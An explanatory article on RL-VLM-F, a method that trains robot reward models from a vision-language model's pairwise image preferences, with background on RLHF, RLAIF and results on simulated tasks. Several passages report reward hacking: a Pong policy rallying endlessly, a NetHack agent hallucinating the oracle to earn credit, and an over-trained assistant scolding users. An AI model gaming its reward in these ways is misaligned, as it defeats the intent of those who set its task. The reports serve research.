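# RL-VLM-F: learning robot rewards from a vision-language model's preferences

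## Learning rewards from comparisons, and the move from human to AI labels

RL-VLM-F trains robots using the judgments of a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The VLM compares two pictures of the robot's workspace and judges which is closer to a goal stated in one sentence. The method then trains a reward function on many of these judgments. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built it from existing work on teaching machines from people's comparisons of behaviour and newer work, developed around chatbots, in which an AI model makes the comparisons.

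### Why rewards for robots are hard to write

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. At each time step, the robot receives the state $s_t$, a description of its situation, and uses a function called the policy to choose an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a number, the reward $r_t$, and moves to the next state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards over time, $\sum_k \gamma^k r(s_k, a_k)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the reward alone defines the task, a robot trained on the wrong reward learns the wrong behavior.

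In many games the score can serve as the reward, but for a robot somebody has to write one. A reward given only when the task is complete is easy to write, but a robot that starts by moving at random may never complete the task, leaving it nothing to learn from. So engineers also reward partial progress, which can take a lot of equipment to measure. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, list accelerometers on doors, thermal cameras for pouring and motion capture for tracking objects. Even then, the reward may encourage the wrong behaviour. When they trained a simulated two-legged walker on its benchmark's hand-written reward, it reached the maximum score walking on one leg. Such problems are common. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said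 the results were less than optimal.

Rewards are harder to write for some tasks than for others. For opening a drawer, the distance the drawer has moved is enough to measure progress. But Wang and colleagues point out that a reward for folding cloth has to track many separate points on the fabric, and that these points can change from one folding task to the next. Yet a person who sees two photographs of a half-folded cloth can often tell at a glance which is closer to finished.

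### Learning the reward from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning exploits that ability. It drops the hand-written reward and learns one from comparisons of behaviour. The idea was already several years old when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it work with deep neural networks. Their system ran three processes side by side:

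1. The policy acted in a simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the currently predicted reward.
2. The system picked pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person, who chose the better one, called a tie, or declined to compare.
3. A second network, the reward model, adjusted its predictions until the preferred clips had the higher totals. The link between totals and choices was the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that one item wins.

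The better reward model then improved the policy, which produced new clips to compare.

With 700 human answers, usually called preference labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. On Atari games it used 5,500 labels, and the results were more mixed. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The method could also teach behaviors for which no reward existed. For example, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which people made in under an hour. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring.

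They also found that labels have to keep arriving while the policy trains. When they collected labels only at the start, the reward model captured just part of the true reward, and the policy maximized that part. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and played endless repeating rallies. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns high predicted reward without doing the task. They also found that the reward model learned far more per comparison from short clips than from single frames, and the PEBBLE experiments suggested the same. RL-VLM-F compares single images, which is the weaker format, but its labels need no human time.

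PEBBLE was designed to learn more from each label. Every time the reward model changes, the rewards stored with the robot's past experience go out of date. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, which is wasteful. PEBBLE keeps the old experience and rescores it with the new reward model. It also has the robot explore before anyone labels anything, using a temporary reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show behaviour worth judging. On simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched an algorithm trained on the true reward. Those labels were ground-truth preferences, computed from the simulator's own reward function. The authors also labelled some clips themselves, and 200 human labels were enough to get the walker onto both legs. RL-VLM-F uses PEBBLE as its learning algorithm but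 gets its labels from a vision-language model.

Human labels for a single task cost little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about $36 of work at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing. But a reward model for drawers doesn't help with cloth, so every new task needs new labels. Someone also has to be on hand throughout the training run, because the labels must keep pace with the policy. Human labeling is therefore workable for a demonstration, but not for a robot that should learn hundreds of skills.

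### Two automatic routes, both from 2023

One way to remove people from reward design is to have a language model write the reward as a program. Eureka gives GPT-4 the source code of the simulated environment and a one-sentence task description, and GPT-4 returns 16 candidate reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each one that runs, ranks the results by a separate task score, and passes the best candidate back to GPT-4 with a summary of how training went. It does this for five rounds in each of five independent runs, producing up to 400 candidate programs per environment. The best programs beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

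*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) needed only a compact Python description of the environment, rather than its source code, and did not need an automatic search. Its generated rewards matched or beat expert ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a later example of this line of research.

The drawback is that these programs need values for variables such as the position of a fingertip or the angle of a hinge. A simulator provides them directly. When Xie and colleagues moved to a real robot arm, their policy needed the positions of the cubes on the table, which they estimated with a depth camera and an image-segmentation model. This works for cubes, but a crumpled cloth has no single position and orientation to estimate. Eureka's approach also requires a task score that can rank hundreds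 of trained policies.

The other route starts from the camera image. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. It measures how well an image fits a caption and cannot answer questions. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used this measurement as the reward, taking the cosine of the angle between the vector for the current image and the vector for a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Nobody had to write reward code or provide labels. A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, with a 100% success rate as judged by one of the authors.

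Crossing arms succeeded 0% of the time and putting hands on hips 64%, probably because CLIP poorly distinguishes both poses from plain standing. Kneeling succeeded 36% of the time with the simulator's default graphics and 91% with more realistic textures. Of the four CLIP models tested, only the largest produced any successful kneeling. The reward therefore depends heavily on how the scene looks, and it blurs the small differences that mark progress in a manipulation task. Wang and colleagues describe rewards of this kind as noisy and note that earlier teams often had to fine-tune the CLIP-style model for the task.

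### AI feedback for language models

A third option was to keep preference-based reinforcement learning and replace only the person making the comparisons. Developers of language models had already done this with text. Their version of preference-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model makes the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the change as replacing the probability that a person would prefer a reply with the probability that the AI judge would. It remains open how closely the two agree and how the judge's bias affects the trained model.

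Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) built the first RLAIF system, described in *Constitutional AI*, to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harms. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful replies. In the second, the assistant wrote two replies to each of a large set of prompts. A feedback model received each pair as a multiple-choice question, along with one of 16 written principles drawn at random, and the probabilities it gave to the two options became the label. The team then trained one reward model on 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than assistants trained on human labels alone. Too much training against the reward model, however, produced an assistant that scolded users or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued,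 and cared for".

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one set of models on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model. (This is Harrison Lee, not Kimin Lee, the first author of PEBBLE.) Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from a baseline trained on neither set of labels 71% of the time. For the model trained on human labels the figure was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred each about equally often. In a separate test of harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of replies harmless when the model was trained on AI labels, and 76% when it was trained on human labels. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

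The same paper tested whether the reward model is needed. In the direct variant, the language model rates each new reply from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the ten scores, weighted by their probabilities. With the same small judge in both cases, evaluators preferred summaries from direct scoring to the baseline's 74% of the time, against 68% for summaries from a policy trained with a reward model on AI preferences. When they compared the two methods head to head, they preferred direct scoring 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suspect that the reward model copies the judge imperfectly and becomes less accurate as the policy's replies move away from those the reward model was trained on.

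This finding is about text and does not directly contradict RL-VLM-F, which uses comparisons because Wang's team considers raw VLM scores noisy and inconsistent. When the team tried scores, they still trained a reward model to reproduce them, whereas the Google team used each score directly as the reward. Direct scoring would also be slow and expensive for a robot, because it would require calling a large VLM at every time step, while a summary needs only one score when it is finished. Staleness is less of a problem for RL-VLM-F, which keeps collecting labels and updating its reward model as the policy changes.

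The system most similar to RL-VLM-F is *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), which trains an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon game that prints short text messages such as "The door opens." on some of its screens. Llama 2, an open language model, compared pairs of these messages, and a reward model learned from its choices before the agent began to train. The agent could then use this reward alone or add it to the game's own. Agents trained on this reward alone achieved higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself.

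An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards succeeded about 30% of the time in a task that required finding a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to eat a hallucinogenic monster and wait until some nearby creature looked like the oracle, which the game counted as success. With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle.

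| | Bai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues (Google) | Klissarov and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who labels | A language model (harmlessness), people (helpfulness) | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 | Gemini-Pro or GPT-4V, VLMs of 2023 |
| What the judge compares | Two replies to a prompt | Two summaries or replies | Two NetHack messages | Two images of the workspace |
| Text that guides the judge | One of 16 principles, drawn at random | Rating instructions for the task | A request to judge play, with a few hints | A one-sentence goal in a fixed template |
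| Human labels mixed in | Yes | No | No | No |
| What learns from the reward | A chat assistant | A small language model | A game-playing agent | A robot's policy |

AI feedback for language models is no longer limited to pairwise labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how it spread to automatic evaluation and to rewards based on written rubrics. RL-VLM-F keeps the original method of training a reward model on labeled pairs, but differs from it in other ways.

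The obvious difference from Motif is that RL-VLM-F uses images. Motif could rely on text because NetHack generates its own captions. A scene such as a rope on a table has no captions, and a program that wrote them would need the exact state, which is hard to get. Klissarov and colleagues expected that better multimodal models could make captions unnecessary. Images replace state information only for the reward, though. In the RL-VLM-F simulations, the policy still received state information from the simulator.

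The judge's instructions are also much narrower. "Harmless" covers so much that Bai and colleagues got steadier results by spreading the labels over 16 principles. In RL-VLM-F, the judge assesses one physical fact, such as how far a cube is from a hole. That leaves less to interpretation, but the reward doesn't account for anything the instructions omit, such as not knocking over the cup beside the cube.

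Progress toward a physical goal can also be measured in simulation. The simulator records how far a drawer is open, for example, so researchers can count the VLM's wrong labels and test whether the finished policy does the job. This check is mostly unavailable outside simulation, because anyone who could compute the true progress would have little need for a VLM. Labels on summaries are harder to check. The best AI labels in the Google study agreed with human labels 78% of the time, but people agree with one another only 73% to 77% of the time on that kind of data, so beyond this level researchers can't tell a mistake from a difference in taste.

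Finally, the reward models have different starting points. Bai's and Lee's teams built theirs from language models already trained on a broad range of text. RL-VLM-F uses a small image network that starts from random weights in the middle of a training run, so everything it learns about drawers or cloth comes from the labels, some of which are wrong.

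## How image pairs become labels and labels become a reward

Because the reward model learns only from labels, RL-VLM-F works only where a VLM can judge the task from pictures. Wang and colleagues assume that the VLM's training data is varied enough for it to reason about new scenes, that it can compare several images at once, and that "a single image or a sequence of images" is enough to show how well the robot is doing. They considered Gemini and GPT-4V, two leading VLMs of 2023, good enough to meet the first two assumptions. In the experiments, the VLM always compares single images. That suits a task like opening a drawer, because a photograph shows how far out the drawer is, though not how hard the robot pulled.

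### The training loop

The user supplies one sentence stating the goal. The policy and the reward model start with random weights. The program keeps three stores: one for the robot's experience, one for camera images and one for preference labels. Training then repeats this cycle:

1. The policy acts. The program records each step (the state, the action, the next state and the reward that the current reward model gives) and saves the camera image.
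2. At fixed intervals, the program draws pairs of images at random from the image store.
3. It sends each pair to the VLM with the goal and stores the label that comes back.
4. The reward model trains on the stored labels, old and new.
5. The updated reward model recomputes the reward of every step in the experience store.
6. The policy trains on the stored experience and goes back to acting.

The policy acts and trains throughout, while steps 2 to 5 happen only occasionally. As in PEBBLE, the algorithm RL-VLM-F builds on, the robot explores before the first query. Müller and Kudenko (2026) rebuilt the loop for a related method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, and also had the robot explore first, for 10,000 steps.

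The policy trains with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that seeks as much reward as possible while acting as randomly as possible. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed it to learn from stored experience as well as fresh experience. One network, the actor, is the policy. Another, the critic, estimates the total future reward $Q(s_t, a_t)$ that follows from taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Training pulls the critic's estimate towards

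$$r_t + \gamma \bar{V}(s_{t+1}),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar{V}(s_{t+1})$ is the estimated value of the next state, including a bonus for randomness. The actor then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.

The VLM's judgments reach the policy only through $r_t$, so the stored rewards have to match the current reward model. Recomputing them, known as relabelling, requires no new queries, because a label concerns two images and stays valid however the policy changes. A small network can do it quickly. When Lee and colleagues tested relabelling in PEBBLE on a simulated four-legged walker, it improved performance significantly. But the critic's estimates still reflect the earlier rewards until further training corrects them, and Müller and Kudenko warn that frequent changes in the reward may slow learning in their version of the loop.

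The reward model gets the camera image, while the policy gets numbers from the simulator. In MetaWorld, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, 39 numbers cover the gripper, the objects and the goal position. For cloth folding, the numbers are the positions of the gripper and of 64 points on the fabric. To relabel a step, the program therefore needs the step's image, and storing these images takes a lot of memory. This is probably why Müller and Kudenko stored 200,000 steps for the methods that learn from images and a million for the others. At their image size of 300 by 300 pixels, 200,000 uncompressed colour images take up about 54 gigabytes.

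The reward model and the VLM can use different kinds of data. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to a robot that helps people dress. The VLM compared ordinary images, but the reward model trained on point clouds, which are three-dimensional measurements from a depth camera.

### The two-stage query

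Each query calls the VLM twice. In the analysis stage, the VLM receives both images and answers three questions in free text: what the first image shows, what the second shows, and whether they differ in terms of achieving the goal. In the labelling stage, it receives the same questions and its answers, and must reply with a single number: 0 if the first image achieves the goal better, 1 if the second does, and -1 if its answers express uncertainty or there is no difference.

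Suppose the first image shows a drawer halfway out and the second shows it closed. A good analysis would describe the two positions and identify the first as nearer the goal, and the labelling stage would turn this into a 0. This second call uses only the text of the analysis, so any detail missing from that text can't affect the label. An ordinary language model could handle the call, but Wang and colleagues used the same VLM for simplicity. Writing the analysis first seems to help, since a version that asked for the label directly did worse on three of four tasks.

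The template is the same for every task except for the goal line. For the drawer task, the goal is "to open the drawer". For Sweep Into, in which a robot arm pushes a cube across a table, it is "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". With this wording, the VLM can rank two images even when the cube is outside the hole in both. In Pass Water, the robot has to move a container close to a red circle "without causing too many water droplets to spill". The VLM therefore has to consider both the container's distance from the circle and the spillage, and the goal line doesn't specify how many droplets are too many.

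Comparison also avoids a weakness of raw scores, which are useful only if the VLM applies the same scale across thousands of separate calls. In RL-VLM-F, the VLM only orders two images within a single call, and the reward model learns a scale from many such orderings.

RL-VLM-F lets the VLM answer -1 instead of choosing between two images, and discards the pair when it does. Without this option, many labels for nearly identical images would be guesses, and the reward model would train on them as if they were real judgments. PEBBLE, by contrast, keeps ties and counts each one as half a vote for each side, which pulls the two rewards together. That makes sense when two clips are equally good, but in RL-VLM-F, -1 can also mean that the VLM's analysis was inconclusive, which is no reason to make the rewards equal. Discarding every -1 does waste queries, however, and the reward model learns nothing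 from real ties.

### From labels to rewards

Let $x_0$ be the first image, $x_1$ the second, and $r(x)$ the reward model's output for image $x$. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the first image is the better one:

$$P(x_0 \succ x_1) = \frac{e^{r(x_0)}}{e^{r(x_0)} + e^{r(x_1)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x_0) - r(x_1))}}$$

Each image in a pair has a single reward, whereas a clip has a total over its frames. Adding the same amount to both images' rewards doesn't change the predicted preference.

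Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly the predicted probabilities fit the labels. For a pair with label $y$, equal to 0 or 1, it is

$$L = -\left[(1 - y)\log P(x_0 \succ x_1) + y \log P(x_1 \succ x_0)\right],$$

averaged over the labelled pairs. One of the two terms is always zero, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the VLM's choice. (In one sentence, the original paper uses the second image's symbol for the first. The formulas here follow the prompt, as Venkataraman and colleagues do.)

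Suppose the reward model currently gives the half-open drawer a reward of 0.2 and the closed one -0.1. The difference is 0.3, so the predicted probability that the half-open drawer is better is $1/(1 + e^{-0.3})$, or about 0.57. If the VLM's label is 0, which matches this prediction, the loss is about 0.55. If the label is 1, the loss is about 0.85. A model that gave both images the same reward would have a loss of about 0.69 with either label. Training on a label of 0 raises the reward for the half-open drawer and lowers the reward for the closed one.

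Training on many comparisons averages out some of the VLM's inconsistency. If the VLM prefers one kind of image to another 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when their rewards differ by about 0.85, which corresponds to a predicted preference probability of 0.7. Occasional wrong labels therefore narrow the gap without reversing the order. But averaging doesn't correct mistakes the VLM makes consistently. If the VLM usually mistakes a closed drawer for an open one, the reward model will learn to reward closed drawers.

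The reward model's output passes through the tanh function, which keeps it between -1 and 1. Two rewards can therefore differ by at most 2, and the predicted probability can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88.$$

So even when the VLM always prefers one image to another, the model can't predict its choice with more than 88% confidence, and the loss for that pair never falls below about 0.13. The bound also caps the loss from a wrong label at about 2.13, which could otherwise be arbitrarily large.

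Lee and colleagues used the same function in PEBBLE, but the limit hardly mattered there because their MetaWorld clips were ten steps long. The total rewards of two clips could differ by up to 20, so the predicted probability could come very close to 1. With single images, the rewards for the whole task have to fit into a range of 2. If a task had ten evenly spaced visible stages, neighbouring stages would differ by only about 0.22, and the model would predict the better one with a probability of just 0.56. The policy can still follow such a reward if it increases from each stage to the next, but errors in the labels can easily hide such small differences.

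### Networks and query budgets

The reward models are small. For MetaWorld and for CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, Wang and colleagues used a four-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image to detect patterns. In Müller and Kudenko's version, the filters have fewer than 100,000 weights in total. For the cloth, rope and water tasks, Wang and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights. In each case they trained an ensemble of three reward models, as PEBBLE did to make reward learning more stable.

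The team also fixed the number of queries per batch, the number of steps between batches and the total number of queries. The last column of the table follows from the other three.

| Task | Queries per batch | Steps between batches | Maximum queries | Steps until the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer, Soccer, Sweep Into | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| CartPole | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
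| Straighten Rope, Pass Water | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 | 600,000 |
| Fold Cloth | 50 | 1,000 | 500 | 10,000 |

In the drawer task, this comes to one query per 100 steps, and the reward model scores all the steps in between. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran RL-VLM-F with an open 78-billion-parameter VLM in *SPEAR*, and a query took about 30 seconds on average. At that speed, querying the VLM for a million steps, one step at a time, would take almost a year.

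At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues reported, a person would need 17 to 28 hours to label the full budget of 20,000. Shorter runs use fewer comparisons, and the schedule for Open Drawer produces only 10,000 queries in the first million steps. Fewer labels may also be enough. Müller and Kudenko tried 5, 10, 20 and 40 queries per batch on four MetaWorld tasks. Five gave the worst results, but the other three gave similar results, so they settled on 20. However, their robot also received a reward for completing the task, so it relied less on the labels than a robot trained with RL-VLM-F does.

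Fold Cloth had far fewer queries because the team used GPT-4V for it and was limited by OpenAI's usage quotas. Its reward model was one of the largest networks but had the least data, with at most 500 labels before abstentions, all from the first 10,000 steps. Each step in this task is a complete pick-and-place movement, so 10,000 steps cover more behaviour than they would in the drawer task. But once the queries run out, no new labels can correct the reward model's scores for behaviour the policy learns later. Christiano and colleagues saw reward hacking in this situation.

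### What a single image leaves out

In CartPole, the policy's input includes the speed of the cart and how fast the pole is turning, but the reward model's input is an image, which shows neither. A pole swinging quickly through the upright position looks the same as one standing still. The method can partly make up for this because the policy maximises the sum of rewards over time. It gets a high reward at every step if the pole stays upright, but only briefly if the pole swings past. For the same reason, a robot gets more total reward for opening a drawer early and leaving it open than for opening it at the last moment.

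Such a sum doesn't help when the problem never appears in the images. Spilled water may stay visible, so the VLM can take it into account later, but a hard push against a drawer handle may leave no trace. Wu and colleagues, who also compare single images, ran into this problem when they trained a real robot arm, which could press too hard on objects while exploring. They limited where the arm could move and added a small penalty whenever an obstacle kept it from completing a commanded movement. That penalty used information about the arm's movement that the VLM's labels didn't provide.

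The order of events can be lost too. If a robot has to rinse a cup before putting it on a shelf, a picture of the cup on the shelf may not show whether the robot rinsed it first. An image can also lack information about the current scene. Distances along the line of sight are hard to judge from a single fixed camera, and Müller and Kudenko point out that the lost information may make it impossible for a VLM to give the correct label.

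Wang and colleagues set up their MetaWorld scenes to make the images easier to judge. They moved the camera so that the target object was clearly visible near the centre, and they made the robot transparent so that the VLM would focus on the object. They suggest that software could remove the arm from images of a real robot. But hiding the arm also hides its progress towards the object. In a drawer task, for example, a gripper touching the handle and one far away produce the same image until the drawer moves, so the reward model can't guide the robot to the handle. The team also started the gripper close to the object in these tasks, so the robot had less to learn without guidance from the reward.

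## What the experiments on simulated and real robots found

Wang and colleagues ran all their 2024 experiments in simulation. Later that year, Venkataraman and colleagues adapted the method to learn from recorded movements instead of live practice, and ran the first test on a real robot.

### Seven simulated tasks

The team used seven simulated tasks. Open Drawer, Sweep Into and Soccer, in which the robot pushes a ball into a goal, came from MetaWorld. Straighten Rope, Pass Water and Fold Cloth, which requires a diagonal fold, came from SoftGym, a benchmark for soft materials and liquids. The last task was CartPole. The team measured how often the policy succeeded on the MetaWorld tasks, and measured its return, the total true reward collected in an episode, on the others. They trained each method five times from different random starting points, and used the same learning algorithm and settings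 for every method so that only the reward differed.

Wang and colleagues compared RL-VLM-F with these alternatives:

- VLM Score asks the same VLM to score a single image from 0 to 1, and trains a reward model to reproduce the scores.
- CLIP Score and BLIP-2 Score use the match between the image and a caption as the reward.
- RoboCLIP uses the match between a video of the whole attempt and a caption. The team ran it only on the MetaWorld tasks.
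- Ground-truth preference replaces the VLM's labels with ground-truth ones, and so stands in for an annotator who never makes a mistake.

RL-VLM-F did better than the first three groups on every task where the team ran them. It also matched or beat ground-truth preference on all seven tasks except Fold Cloth. The results are learning curves, so "matched" means that two curves ended close together. The final images from the SoftGym tasks also showed the difference. The RL-VLM-F policy straightened the rope fully and delivered the water without spilling any, while the baselines left the rope partly bent and either spilled a lot of water or didn't move the glass.

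Some of the baselines were weak. CLIP Score and BLIP-2 Score solved only CartPole, the easiest task. RoboCLIP works best with a video demonstration, but none of the other methods had demonstrations, so the team used its text-only version, which RoboCLIP's developers had already found inferior. VLM Score is the more useful comparison because it used the same VLM, number of queries and reward network as RL-VLM-F. It did worse than RL-VLM-F on all seven tasks.

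On Sweep Into, RL-VLM-F beat ground-truth preference, which should have been the upper limit. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the benchmark's reward function includes a reward for grasping the cube, though the robot can push the cube into the hole without grasping it. The VLM's instructions mentioned only the distance between the cube and the hole. If they are right, ground-truth preference is a flawed reference on this task, and some of the labels the team counted as VLM errors may have been reasonable.

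The team also made the tasks easier. They moved the MetaWorld cameras, made the robot invisible in the images, started the gripper near the object, and gave the policy exact state information from the simulator. They simplified the soft-material tasks in other ways. In Fold Cloth, the robot already held a corner of the cloth and only had to choose where to put it down. In Straighten Rope, it already held both ends. In Pass Water, the glass could move only along a straight line, so each action was a single number.

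Most of these choices applied to every method, so they don't explain why RL-VLM-F did better. RoboCLIP was an exception, because the team left the robot visible for it, as its developers had done. But the choices do limit what the absolute results mean. For example, the policy that straightened a rope already held its ends and was given the exact position of every part of it, so it didn't have to find the rope, pick it up or track it through a camera.

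### Why scores failed on the drawer

VLM Score failed most clearly on Open Drawer. Its reward model predicted zero reward throughout a recording of a robot successfully opening the drawer. According to the team, the VLM had given most images a score of 0 during training, so the reward model learned to predict 0 for everything.

The prompt partly explains the zeros, because it defined a score of 1 as the goal being achieved but didn't define a score for a slightly open drawer. An untrained policy also produces few images of open drawers. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the same imbalance in a method where a VLM sorts behaviour into rating classes. Early in training, most of the ratings are "bad".

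The training loss makes the imbalance worse. VLM Score minimises the mean squared error between the predicted score and the VLM's score. Suppose the VLM gives 95 out of 100 images a 0 and the other five a 0.5. A network that always predicts 0 then has an error of

$$\frac{95 \times 0^2 + 5 \times 0.5^2}{100} = 0.0125,$$

which leaves little to gain from learning what distinguishes those five images. And if the reward is zero everywhere, the policy has no reason to open the drawer, so the next batch of images will probably contain closed drawers too.

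A reward model trained on comparisons can't get a low loss by giving every image the same reward, because that leaves the loss at about 0.69. To reduce it, the model has to find differences between the images, even when the drawer is nearly closed in both. That helps only if the VLM can identify which image shows the drawer further open.

### How accurate the labels were

Wang and colleagues compared the VLM's labels with ground-truth preferences. They sorted the image pairs into ten groups by how much their images differed in true progress towards the goal, then counted correct labels, wrong labels and abstentions in each group. As the difference grew, the VLM generally gave more correct labels and fewer wrong ones, and abstained less. This pattern was clearest for CartPole, Open Drawer and Soccer. Overall, correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task.

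The VLM was least reliable on pairs of similar images, which are common early in training, when the robot has achieved little. Telling similar images apart also matters later, when the policy has nearly finished the task and must be rewarded for the last small improvement.

These results are for models from 2023. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) reports a test of later VLMs on 100 image pairs per task, with tasks from Gym (the source of CartPole), MetaWorld, SoftGym and the Minecraft benchmark MineDojo. Gemini-2.0-Flash, which has since been superseded, chose the better image more than 70% of the time on every task. GPT-4.1-nano was noticeably less accurate on most of them. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results, because accuracy depends heavily on how different the paired images are.

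The reward models trained on the 2023 labels were usable but noisy. The team plotted the predicted reward, averaged over three reward models, along a successful attempt at each MetaWorld task. Ideally the curve would rise steadily with progress. The curves followed progress better than those of VLM Score, CLIP or BLIP-2, but they had many small dips. A policy could get stuck at a dip, because the next step towards the goal would temporarily lower its reward.

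On Open Drawer and Soccer, the learned reward still peaked when the robot had made the most progress. On Sweep Into, it didn't, even though this was the task where RL-VLM-F beat ground-truth preference. A reward curve from one successful attempt covers only a small part of what the policy encounters in training, so it's an imperfect guide to the policy's final performance.

Two further experiments tested the labelling procedure. The first, mentioned earlier, used the three MetaWorld tasks and Straighten Rope. Skipping the analysis stage gave worse results on three of the four tasks.

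A second experiment compared VLMs on Fold Cloth. Gemini-Pro, which the team used for the other six tasks, did poorly, while GPT-4V did much better. The team suggests that cloth requires more complex visual reasoning. They also used GPT-4V for VLM Score on this task to keep its comparison with RL-VLM-F fair. On a real robot, with no true return to measure, someone would have had to watch the robot to notice Gemini-Pro's failure.

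### Learning from recorded data

RL-VLM-F needs a robot to practise for hundreds of thousands of steps, which is slow with real hardware and can be dangerous near people. In Offline RL-VLM-F, Venkataraman and colleagues, including several members of the original team, replaced the practice with a fixed set of recordings. They trained the reward model on the VLM's labels until it converged, then used it to assign a reward to every recorded step. Finally, they used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the recordings without any new attempts.

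The difficulty in offline learning is that the policy can't test an action that the recordings don't contain. The team used implicit Q-learning, which avoids the problem by estimating values only from recorded actions. It trains the policy to maximise the average of

$$e^{\beta (Q(s,a) - V(s))} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

over the recorded steps. Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses the recorded action, $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ are value estimates like those in soft actor-critic, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly their difference counts. In effect, the policy copies the recordings but gives more weight to actions that turned out better than usual.

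If every step gets the same reward and no recording ends early, all actions lead to the same total, so $Q(s,a)$ equals $V(s)$ and every weight is $e^0 = 1$. The policy then copies all the recorded actions, good and bad. This makes a constant reward a useful baseline. If it works as well as the VLM's reward, the labels have contributed nothing.

Venkataraman and colleagues tested four of the simulated tasks with recordings of three qualities. The random data came from a policy acting at random, the medium data from a partly trained policy, and the expert data from a fully trained one. The table shows success rates for Open Drawer and Soccer and returns for the other two tasks, averaged over three runs. Higher is better for both measures. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions without using any reward.

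| Task | Data | True reward | VLM labels | Constant reward | Behaviour cloning | CLIP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer | Random | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| | Medium | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| | Expert | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Soccer | Random | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| | Medium | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| | Expert | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
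| CartPole | Random | -94 | -213 | -2,538 | -1,817 | -2,672 |
| | Medium | -99 | -145 | -237 | -165 | -270 |
| | Expert | -84 | -79 | -81 | -79 | -80 |
| Straighten Rope | Random | 20.9 | 16.7 | 8.7 | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| | Medium | 14.3 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| | Expert | 20.6 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 |

The best evidence for the VLM's labels comes from the random data. On Open Drawer, these labels raised the success rate from 0.19 with a constant reward to 0.91, close to the 0.99 with the true reward. On the other three tasks, the VLM reward also gave better results on random data than anything except the true reward. On medium data, the VLM reward made little difference except on CartPole. Diffusion Policy, a more advanced method of copying recordings, scored 20.3 on the medium rope data, well above the 14.6 with VLM labels.

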